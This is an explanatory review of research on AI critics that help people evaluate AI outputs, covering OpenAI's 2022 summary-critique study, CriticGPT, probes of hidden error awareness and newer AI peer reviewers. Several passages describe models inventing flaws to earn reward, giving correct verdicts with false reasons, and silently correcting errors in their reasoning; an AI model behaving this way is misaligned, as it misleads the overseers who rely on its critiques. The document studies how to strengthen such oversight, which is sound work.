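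Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such results are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. They found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis had told participants whether their decisions were right. The typical study was one session of about 30 decisions, without practice. The table shows their estimates of how human and AI together compared with the better of the two alone. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability according to the statistical model.

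| Experimental conditions | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without AI explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Outcome feedback was associated with better results mainly when the AI also explained its output, where Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60 (0 to 0.94). This would make sense if people find explanations persuasive whether or not the AI is right. Learning the outcomes can show them which explanations tend to accompany errors. Without that feedback, they may just become more trusting.

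However, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive outcome feedback or not. The comparison is between different experiments, and researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AI systems. If they tended to choose tasks that people do better than the AI, their studies would show good results even if the feedback did nothing, because people and AI together generally do well on such tasks. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the features coded in the original meta-analysis one at a time, but several features acting together, or one that nobody coded, could still explain it. The estimate for feedback with explanations also rests on only 24 effects.

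Randomised experiments give a less encouraging picture. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Some also saw charts explaining the AI's prediction, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided. The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice:

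weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction).

Someone who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing the AI's prediction of 80% gives that prediction a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. Outcome feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The feedback reduced prediction errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the other. It worked no better with explanations than without them.

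The gain was small partly because feedback made people react more extremely to the AI's advice. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's own rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from the AI's advice rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Ahn and colleagues found that people often contradicted the AI after following it had made an earlier prediction worse. But whether two people go on a second date surely depends partly on chance, so a single bad outcome is little evidence of an adviser's quality. The result is therefore evidence against Berger and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it, since people might learn more from clearer outcomes or from more than about ten of them.

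Outcomes were clearer in Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the third experiment, the AI was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. The researchers also randomly chose which students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the student gave in.

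| AI's record on the first four questions | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students could not tell the good adviser from the bad one, and the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. With feedback, they learned to resist the bad adviser but also to trust the good one. This made them more likely to follow the good adviser when it was wrong, which is clear over-reliance because these students had the right answer and gave it up. The experiment shows only the harm of such trust, because the AI was always wrong on the last question. An adviser with a good record will usually be right, so following it may raise accuracy overall.

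Outcome feedback is also difficult to give to evaluators of AI outputs, because someone has to know the right answer. Companies could train evaluators on easier items or on planted flaws, but a critic that is reliable on those may be less reliable on harder items. Evaluators who had rightly learned to trust the critic in training would then trust it too much on the harder items.

### Evidence on attention to the self

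None of these experiments recorded whether people were thinking about the task or about themselves. The ICLR trial compared comments with no comments, not comments on the text with comments on the reviewer's competence. Its results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that people adopt specific suggestions that are easy to carry out. About 73% of the reviews that received comments stayed essentially unchanged. Hurt pride could be one reason, but so could lack of time, since reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise.

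The closest evidence is *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a separate study of how the ICLR reviewers experienced the comments. Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their authority as evaluators, and they doubted the substantive value of the feedback. They may have been defending their self-image, or they may have sensibly judged that the AI was better at spotting vague sentences than at assessing research. Resistance also does not necessarily mean worse performance, since reviewers should reject mistaken comments.

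The harm in the experiment by Jones and colleagues can be explained without attention to the self. It seems that students learned how far to trust the AI, and that the last question was an exception to what they had learned. Learning the correct answers made them more likely to accept a false claim from an adviser that had been right, and less likely to accept one from an adviser that had been wrong. If feedback had simply distracted or upset them, its effect should not have reversed with the adviser's record.

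## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an AI's critiques of an answer help people find its flaws. The answers were short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. These summaries are not hard to judge, and OpenAI estimated that each takes about ten minutes. An easy task leaves the AI less room to help, but it also lets people check whether a critique is right.

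### How the researchers trained the critic

Contractors wrote questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, and answered them with more than 6,000 summaries. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on these examples so that it could write similar summaries. Contractors then read the model's summaries, decided whether each had a flaw, and described the flaws they found. This produced about 15,000 critiques for further training. In the last round, the model wrote critiques itself, and contractors judged whether each was valid and helpful.

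One story, for example, was about a quiet king in the video game Minecraft. A summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

The researchers trained a single model to write summaries, detect flaws, write critiques and judge critiques. They wanted the critic to be able to find any mistake that the summarising model could recognise. They did not use reinforcement learning, so the critic mostly imitated the contractors and was unlikely to raise a point that none of them would have raised.

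The model's judgement of a critique came out as a number:

helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) is the probability the model gives to the answer "yes" when asked whether the critique is helpful. The score was a rough guide at best. In the published samples, a contractor rejected one critique with a score of 0.83 and accepted another with a score of 0.13.

### The assistance experiment

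Evaluators from the same pool of contractors received a question, a summary and a fairly long passage. They had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Half of them also saw critiques from the model, which wrote eight. The interface removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness score and displayed the scores. Evaluators could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it.

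Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. In one misleading summary, soldiers took away a girl's mother, but in the story they took her father. Six evaluators worked on each question, two per summary, one with help and one without, so nobody saw the same text twice.

With help, evaluators listed about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. The misleading summaries provide the best evidence because their writers knew what was wrong with them. These writers checked whether evaluators had found the planted flaw and whether the evaluators' other critiques were valid. The table gives the results, with one standard error in brackets where the researchers reported it.

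| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who found the planted flaw | 27% (±5) | 45% (±5) |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 (±0.07) | 0.96 (±0.09) |
| Share of evaluators' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The 18-point difference in the first row is about 2.5 times its standard error (√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Critiques helped evaluators find real flaws, although more than half still missed the planted one.

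The number of invalid critiques per summary rose with help, because the total number of critiques rose while the share that were valid stayed nearly constant. Dividing the second row by the third gives about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it, of which about 0.23 and 0.39 were invalid. None of these figures measures false alarms, since every misleading summary was flawed.

Assisted evaluators adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided evaluators found on their own. Since the total rose by only half, the assisted evaluators must have written about half as many critiques themselves. The model may have listed flaws they would have found anyway, or they may have searched less once they had a list. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, which may reflect uncritical acceptance or just that a correct one-sentence critique seldom needs editing.

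Most of the additional critiques were minor, though evaluators also reported more flaws that they considered major or critical. Complaints about omissions increased the most, while complaints about factual errors rose modestly. Every summary leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always point to a real omission, and the evaluator has to decide whether it matters.

### Why did the ratings fall?

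Unaided evaluators found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries, and they rated the model's summaries 5.6 on average. Assisted evaluators criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The assisted evaluators may have noticed real flaws that the others missed, but a list of complaints may also make any summary look worse, whether or not the complaints are important.

Two of the published samples show how each could happen. In one, the story was about a woman and an old man who meet in a lift. The unaided evaluator rated the model's summary 7. The evaluator with help rated it 3 and pointed out that it failed to mention that the two already knew each other, a serious omission because the question was about these characters. The other summary listed the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The unaided evaluator rated it 7, and the evaluator with help rated it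 5 because it didn't say that the Treasury is the finance department of the island's government. The question hadn't asked for that, and the model gave this critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17. Different people gave the two ratings in each case, so some of the difference may just reflect how strict they were.

Some of the fall in ratings follows from the scale, because a 7 means the summary is perfect and an evaluator who has accepted a critique can hardly give that rating. Evaluators probably also gave lower ratings to summaries they would have criticised anyway. With help, they criticised an additional 24 summaries in every 100. If the fall of 0.7 points had come only from those, each would have lost about 2.9 points (0.7 / 0.24), which is a lot for critiques that were mostly minor.

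Nobody had established what rating each summary deserved, so the experiment can't show whether 4.9 was more accurate than 5.6. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may be impossible to distinguish from a good critique of a poor one. They could have tested for suggestion by giving some evaluators critiques known to be false. If ratings had fallen just as much, suggestion would have been the better explanation. The displayed helpfulness scores might also have anchored evaluators' ratings.

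### Choosing between two summaries

RLHF relies on comparisons, so lower ratings would do little harm if they fell equally for every answer. Saunders and colleagues had begun with a comparison task, which they describe briefly in an appendix. Evaluators chose the better of two summaries, with or without critiques, and the researchers used the combined verdict of five unaided evaluators as ground truth.

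Human-written critiques made the choices significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques improved accuracy slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed much more labour to show an effect. They chose critique-writing partly because they expected it to be the easiest way to measure an effect.

An evaluator who learns of two more flaws in each of two summaries may be no closer to knowing which is better. Critiques help with that choice only if they reveal a difference in quality. Human critiques apparently did so more often, which fits the study's finding that contractors judged them helpful much more often than the model's.

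The ground truth was imperfect, though. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five unaided evaluators had missed, an evaluator who took it into account could be marked wrong for making a better choice. Nor does a small, statistically insignificant effect show that critiques had no effect. But McAleese and colleagues later found that a newer critic, trained on code, also did not significantly help people choose between a working and a failing program.

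### Four critiques or eight

In an earlier test, the researchers varied the number of critiques that evaluators saw. The table gives the averages per summary, with one standard error in brackets.

| Critiques shown | Critiques found | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 (±0.05) | 6.27 (±0.31) |
| 4 | 1.06 (±0.07) | 5.82 (±0.27) |
| 8 | 1.31 (±0.08) | 6.26 (±0.27) |

Showing evaluators four critiques raised the average number they found by 0.32, and showing them four more raised it by another 0.25, so the benefit had not levelled off at eight. Evaluators gained about one critique for every 14 they were shown (8 / 0.57). They took no measurably longer with eight critiques than when working alone. Showing them four may have saved time, but the difference of 0.45 minutes is within the margin of error.

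The test counted critiques without checking whether they were valid, so it can't show whether eight critiques are better than four for accuracy. A longer list also gives evaluators more chances to accept a false claim or a nitpick.

Saunders and colleagues also tried adding quotations from the passage to support each critique. The quotations did not help evaluators find more flaws, but they saved almost a minute. Simply highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the passage saved nearly as much time.

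### The gap between detecting a flaw and describing it

A critic can only help with flaws that it can describe. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their model could detect flaws it didn't put into words, just as people often recognise things they can't explain, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. To test this, they took pairs of summaries that the model had written for the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one.

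To test detection, the researchers used the model's score for how likely a summary was to contain any flaw and kept the summary with the lower score. To test description, they had the model write a critique of each summary, had a person judge whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and kept the summary with the less severe flaw. If the score alone picks out better summaries than the critiques do, the model has detected something that its critiques leave out.

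The score picked out better summaries than the critiques did. Its advantage was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that the gap would close as models grew. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it. Among tasks with answers that a program could check, the score did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

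OpenAI concluded that models "know about" some problems that they can't or don't articulate. Part of the gap could instead come from scores that are right even though the model identified no flaw, for instance because it recognised the writing style of a careless contractor. In those cases the model has no hidden critique to reveal. The measurement may also understate the gap, because a person filtered out the invalid critiques but nobody corrected the scores.

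The gap limits how much critics can help evaluators. An evaluator can look up a date that the critic flags as wrong, but if the critic only gives a summary a 90% chance of being flawed, the evaluator has nothing to check and must either trust the number or ignore it. If evaluators ignore it, training may reward answers with flaws that the critic can't explain.

However, critiques can sometimes achieve more than a score can. Suppose no programmer knows about a certain kind of security hole. People can't label code that contains it as insecure, so a model trained on their labels won't learn to detect it. But if a critic describes how an attack would work, a programmer may be able to confirm it.

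### What later studies found about the gap

Much of the later research looks inside the model for signs that it has detected an error. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether its solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.95 on one small model and between 0.72 and 0.85 on four others. But the model's stated confidence hardly differed between wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) and right ones (4.87).

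The probe may not have detected anything that a critic could describe, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The probe could predict failure fairly well (0.79) from the first step of a solution, before any mistake had appeared in the text. It may have detected only that the model tends to fail at this kind of problem. When Yuan and colleagues had models retry exactly the solutions that were wrong, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so learning that an answer was wrong did little to help the models find out why.

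Internal activations don't always add much to the information in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations raised the AUROC for two models by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, compared with signals from the output alone. On a task where those output signals were already nearly perfect, the gain was less than 0.005.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that models correct errors without saying so. They inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 43%, so the pattern does not hold for all models. It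 may also depend on the errors being artificial, since without inserted errors a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases.

Comparing a model's verdict with the reason it gives is more useful to evaluators. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to judge 888 mathematical proofs that experts had already checked. They scored the verdicts alone, then gave credit only for verdicts whose explanation agreed with the experts'. The table shows four models and the average of all eleven. The last column is calculated from the models' accuracy on valid proofs.

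| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Average of eleven | 57.5% | 45.2% | 14.7% |

On average, about one in five correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation (12.3 / 57.5). Some of these rejections may have been lucky. The models failed to explain the real flaw in 54.8% of the flawed proofs, but still rejected 22% of those (12.3 / 54.8). They also rejected 14.7% of the valid proofs, which had no serious flaw. Only the difference, about 8 points, suggests that the models detected flaws they couldn't describe, because a general tendency to reject proofs could account for the rest.

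A critique with a correct verdict but a wrong reason can mislead a careful evaluator. Someone who checks the critique and finds that the flaw it describes doesn't exist may conclude that the proof is sound, and so do worse than someone who trusted the verdict without reading the explanation.

A model can reach the right verdict by luck even more easily when it only has to choose the better of two answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with those of human judges. In one example, two OpenAI models chose the same set of advertising slogans. The larger model, o3, pointed out that the other set broke the 100-character limit, and gave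 three of the four reasons on the human list. The smaller o3-mini gave none of the four and praised the emojis. Across the whole test, even the best models gave only about 40% of the human reasons. This figure may be too low, because a model could give a valid reason that the human judges hadn't thought of.

Training can produce this kind of gap if developers reward a model only for correct verdicts, because the reward then doesn't depend on whether its explanations are correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how a model that grades proofs can earn the full reward by predicting the experts' score, even if it invents the flaws it reports. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and made its judgement part of the reward. The two 2026 studies of preference judgements instead rewarded agreement with human reasons, and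 found that this made the verdicts more accurate as well.

Critics can sometimes describe flaws that a model trained specifically to detect flaws has missed. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise code in which contractors had planted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

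## Critiques of code: OpenAI's CriticGPT

Versions of CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that McAleese and colleagues trained to review Python code, caught those bugs. The code came from ChatGPT's answers to programming requests in OpenAI's training data, and was harder to judge than the summaries in the 2022 experiment. The summary critic mostly imitated contractors, but CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning. CriticGPT could therefore learn to point out bugs that contractors would have missed, provided they could tell a good critique from a bad one.

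### Planting bugs to train the critic

A critique is hard to judge without knowing what is wrong with the program. A contractor may not notice that a critique overlooks the main bug, or may be unable to check an obscure claim. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to insert the bugs themselves.

In one example, a program has to create several separate lists. The contractor changes one line so that it creates a single list and several references to it. The program looks much the same, but editing any of the lists now changes all of them. The contractor then explains the bug in writing, as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors could run a critic on the altered program, and the researchers asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably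 subtler.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from AI models and one made from their own explanation. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

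Contractors agreed with each other less often when they compared critiques of programs without planted bugs, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did.

But the training also led CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. Before the researchers added the search described below, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on those errors.

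### Trading missed bugs against hallucinated flaws

CriticGPT critiques a program by quoting passages from it and commenting on each one. A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by searching over many possible critiques.

The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage, and the critic writes four versions of a first comment. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two. The critic then has to quote another passage for each of these and writes four continuations of each, making eight. After three rounds of this, there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of

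reward score + b × number of quoted passages,

where b is a bonus that the researchers set.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes four and scores 0.7 (these numbers are invented). If each quoted passage adds a bonus of b, the totals are equal when 1.0 + 2b = 0.7 + 4b, so the search picks the longer critique only when b is above 0.15. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages, and used the setting that averaged four as the default.

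A longer list of problems can include minor ones, as in CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function. After correctly flagging the insecure path check, CriticGPT complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates the severity of its other points. A smaller bonus might have removed this complaint, but it might also have removed the only comment about a real bug in another program.

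The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect separate human judgements and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive. The best setting also depends on how common flaws are, because false alarms reduce accuracy more when most answers are sound.

### How the critiques compared with human reviews

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors, which were mistakes in ChatGPT's code that a contractor had noticed during normal work. The natural errors were easier to find and less severe than the planted bugs. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, but they could see a description of the known bug. The table gives the results for natural errors, where 50% means no preference.

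| Comparison | First preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and an unaided contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT and an unaided contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but would still exclude 50%. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Even ChatGPT, without special training as a critic, caught many more planted bugs than contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to contractors making fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

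OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the second row of the table by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred the assisted review in about 60% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, not that people caught 60% more bugs or became 60% more accurate.

Contractors who had help started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in as a draft of their review, which they could then change. They often deleted comments or left them as they were, but less often reworded them or added their own. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. These reviews contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than reviews by unaided contractors.

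So the contractors seem to have mainly filtered CriticGPT's critiques, removing some false claims but reporting few bugs that it had missed. This was still useful, because no search setting made CriticGPT alone as complete with so few spurious claims. But contractors probably left in some false claims that they would never have made themselves. Having them write their own reviews before seeing the critique could have shown which bugs they found alone and which false claims they adopted from it.

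These results measure the quality of reviews, not whether evaluators reached the right verdict. Every program in both test sets contained a known bug, so the tests could not show whether hallucinated flaws would lead contractors to reject correct programs.

The researchers may also have undercounted the hallucinated flaws. The contractors who looked for them came from the same pool as those who had missed many of the planted bugs, and a convincing false claim could have fooled them. The contractors agreed less often on whether a critique contained a hallucinated flaw than on whether it caught the known bug.

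OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing hallucinated flaws, but didn't report how often this happens. In the same announcement, it said it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into the process people use to label ChatGPT's answers.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these were not code, so they differed from CriticGPT's training data. If the critique reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

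It is tempting to conclude that critiques made people four times as good at finding overlooked flaws, but the two groups of answers were different. The 6% came from "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% came only from those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues don't say how large a share that was. Suppose it was a quarter. The contractors with critiques would then have marked down

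0.25 × 24% = 6%

of all the "flawless" answers, exactly as many as contractors without critiques. CriticGPT might have done no more than pick out the answers that a second reader would have marked down anyway. If it had reported a problem in half of the answers, the result would be 12%, and selection alone could not explain it.

Flagging suspicious answers is valuable in itself because it saves people from rereading everything. The researchers also found that critiques with high reward scores were more likely to reveal a real problem and less likely to contain hallucinations, so a company could review those first. Helping someone understand an answer they are already reading is a separate benefit.

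The power of suggestion may also have raised the 24% figure, as it may have lowered the ratings of summaries in the 2022 experiment. The contractors did not accept everything, since in the other 76% of cases they reported no problem that substantially lowered the rating. But here too, nobody established what ratings the answers deserved.

A better test would give the selected answers to two groups of raters, one with the critiques and one without. The difference between the groups' ratings would measure the effect of reading a critique, separately from selection. Researchers would still need experts' verdicts to find out whether the critiques made the ratings more accurate or only lower.

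### The experiment on competition problems

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe experiments that did measure verdicts against ground truth. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming competition problems many times, then collected pairs of solutions in which one passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct and could not run the code. Some also saw one AI-written critique of each solution.

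Contractors with critiques did slightly better than those without, but the difference could have been due to chance. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so a critic could have helped them a lot.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for the critic. They had to generate many solutions to find a pair that people struggled to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution, and it could not spot the resulting bugs. They used an early critic without the search, so the final CriticGPT might have done better. The ban on running code may also have contributed, because it prevented contractors from using the quickest way to check a claim about a bug.

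This negative result appears in an appendix but deserves more weight, because it comes from the study's only direct test of whether critiques help people decide which answer is correct. Elsewhere, McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and in turn to better models. They warn that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent new biases into people's judgements. They tested mostly short programs with bugs that a comment could point to in one place. Bugs that arise from how several files interact may be much harder to explain in a critique.

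### How good newer critics are

AI models have improved greatly since 2024, and researchers now test them as critics of work that only specialists can judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess peer reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Some of the reviews were the journals' own, and the others came from three AI models that could search the web and read the manuscript, supplementary files and code.

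The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. For each paper, the scientist also chose the best and worst human reviewers.

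| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more significant points than even the best human reviewer, but about one in six of their points was incorrect or unclear, roughly twice the best human's rate. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human.

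The comparison is not completely fair to either side. The same scientist chose the best human reviewer and rated that reviewer's criticisms, which favours the human. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and typically made seven. This limit probably raised the average significance of the AI's points, since a reviewer with only five has good reason to leave out trivial ones, although Kim and colleagues consider it a handicap for the AI. The scientists could also probably recognise the AI reviews by their distinctive format of quotations with comments on each. When a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time.

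In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI review had reported something missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave the equation. An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by searching the paper.

More often, the AI did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the scientist who assessed the review explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. Someone from outside the field could confirm that the details were missing and still give the criticism far too much weight.

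Using several AI critics may also help less than expected, because their criticisms overlap more than those of human reviewers. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of it, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. If three AI critics agree, an evaluator should not treat their agreement as three independent judgments, since they may share the same misunderstanding. AI critics still add something to a human panel, since about 26% of their points had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

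Kim and colleagues also built an automated test in which an AI judge assesses the criticisms. It measures what share of an AI reviewer's points are good on all three criteria, and what share of the human reviewers' good points the AI reviewer also makes. These shares were 94% and 27% for GPT-5.4, but 53% and 38% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, so models still differ in how they balance completeness against spurious criticism. When GPT-5.4 could make up to fifteen points instead of five, it made 42% of the human reviewers' good points, and 95% of its own points were still good. A longer critique therefore need not be less accurate if the critic had been leaving out good points.

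### Critics and subtle flaws in research designs

Rating an AI's criticisms reveals little about the flaws it misses. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by planting flaws, much as OpenAI's contractors had done with code. They used AI to turn experiments from published machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,050 words, and then to write a second version of each with one methodological flaw. The change typically affected only 2% of the text. For example, one method might get more tuning than its rival, or information from the test data might leak into training.

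Each model read two versions of a proposal and had to choose the sounder one. It compared them once in each order and got full credit only if it chose correctly both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. On 1,858 pairs, the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose correctly in both orders about 78% to 79% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice often depended on which version it read first.

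A critic usually sees one answer and has no sound version to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and no other model did better. Recognizing a flawed proposal on its own is therefore still much harder for AI than finding the difference between a good proposal and a bad one.

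The models often identified the planted flaw but dismissed it. One model recognised that captions in the flawed design leaked information, but chose that design because it disclosed the leak. Others chose the flawed version because it was more specific or followed common practice. A critic that reasons like this could mislead an evaluator badly, because it would mention the real problem and give a plausible reason to ignore it.

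On the harder pairs, two models became more accurate when the researchers told them that one of the designs contained a flaw. Every pair in the test did contain a flawed design, but in practice, a critic told the same thing about a sound proposal might invent a flaw. Giving the models separate critiques of both designs, with the problems sorted by severity, also helped, though the evaluators here were AIs rather than humans.

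The scores are lower partly because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample, from which the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. In the others, the change may be a reasonable alternative or the flaw may not matter, so some of the models' apparent mistakes weren't mistakes.

### A source of known errors

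To test whether critiques improve people's verdicts, researchers need both sound and flawed answers, and they need to know what is wrong with the flawed ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions to difficult questions in mathematics, science, medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts checked which solutions were correct and marked or described the errors in the others. A study could show people a mixture of correct and flawed solutions, with and without critiques, and count both misses and false alarms. It could also check whether people who rejected a solution had found the real error. Some of the errors are artificial, like CriticGPT's planted bugs, and may differ from those that AI models make naturally.

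Recchia and colleagues tested models released by mid-2025 and found that the best ones did as well as human experts on most of the datasets. On medical questions, the best model correctly described the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

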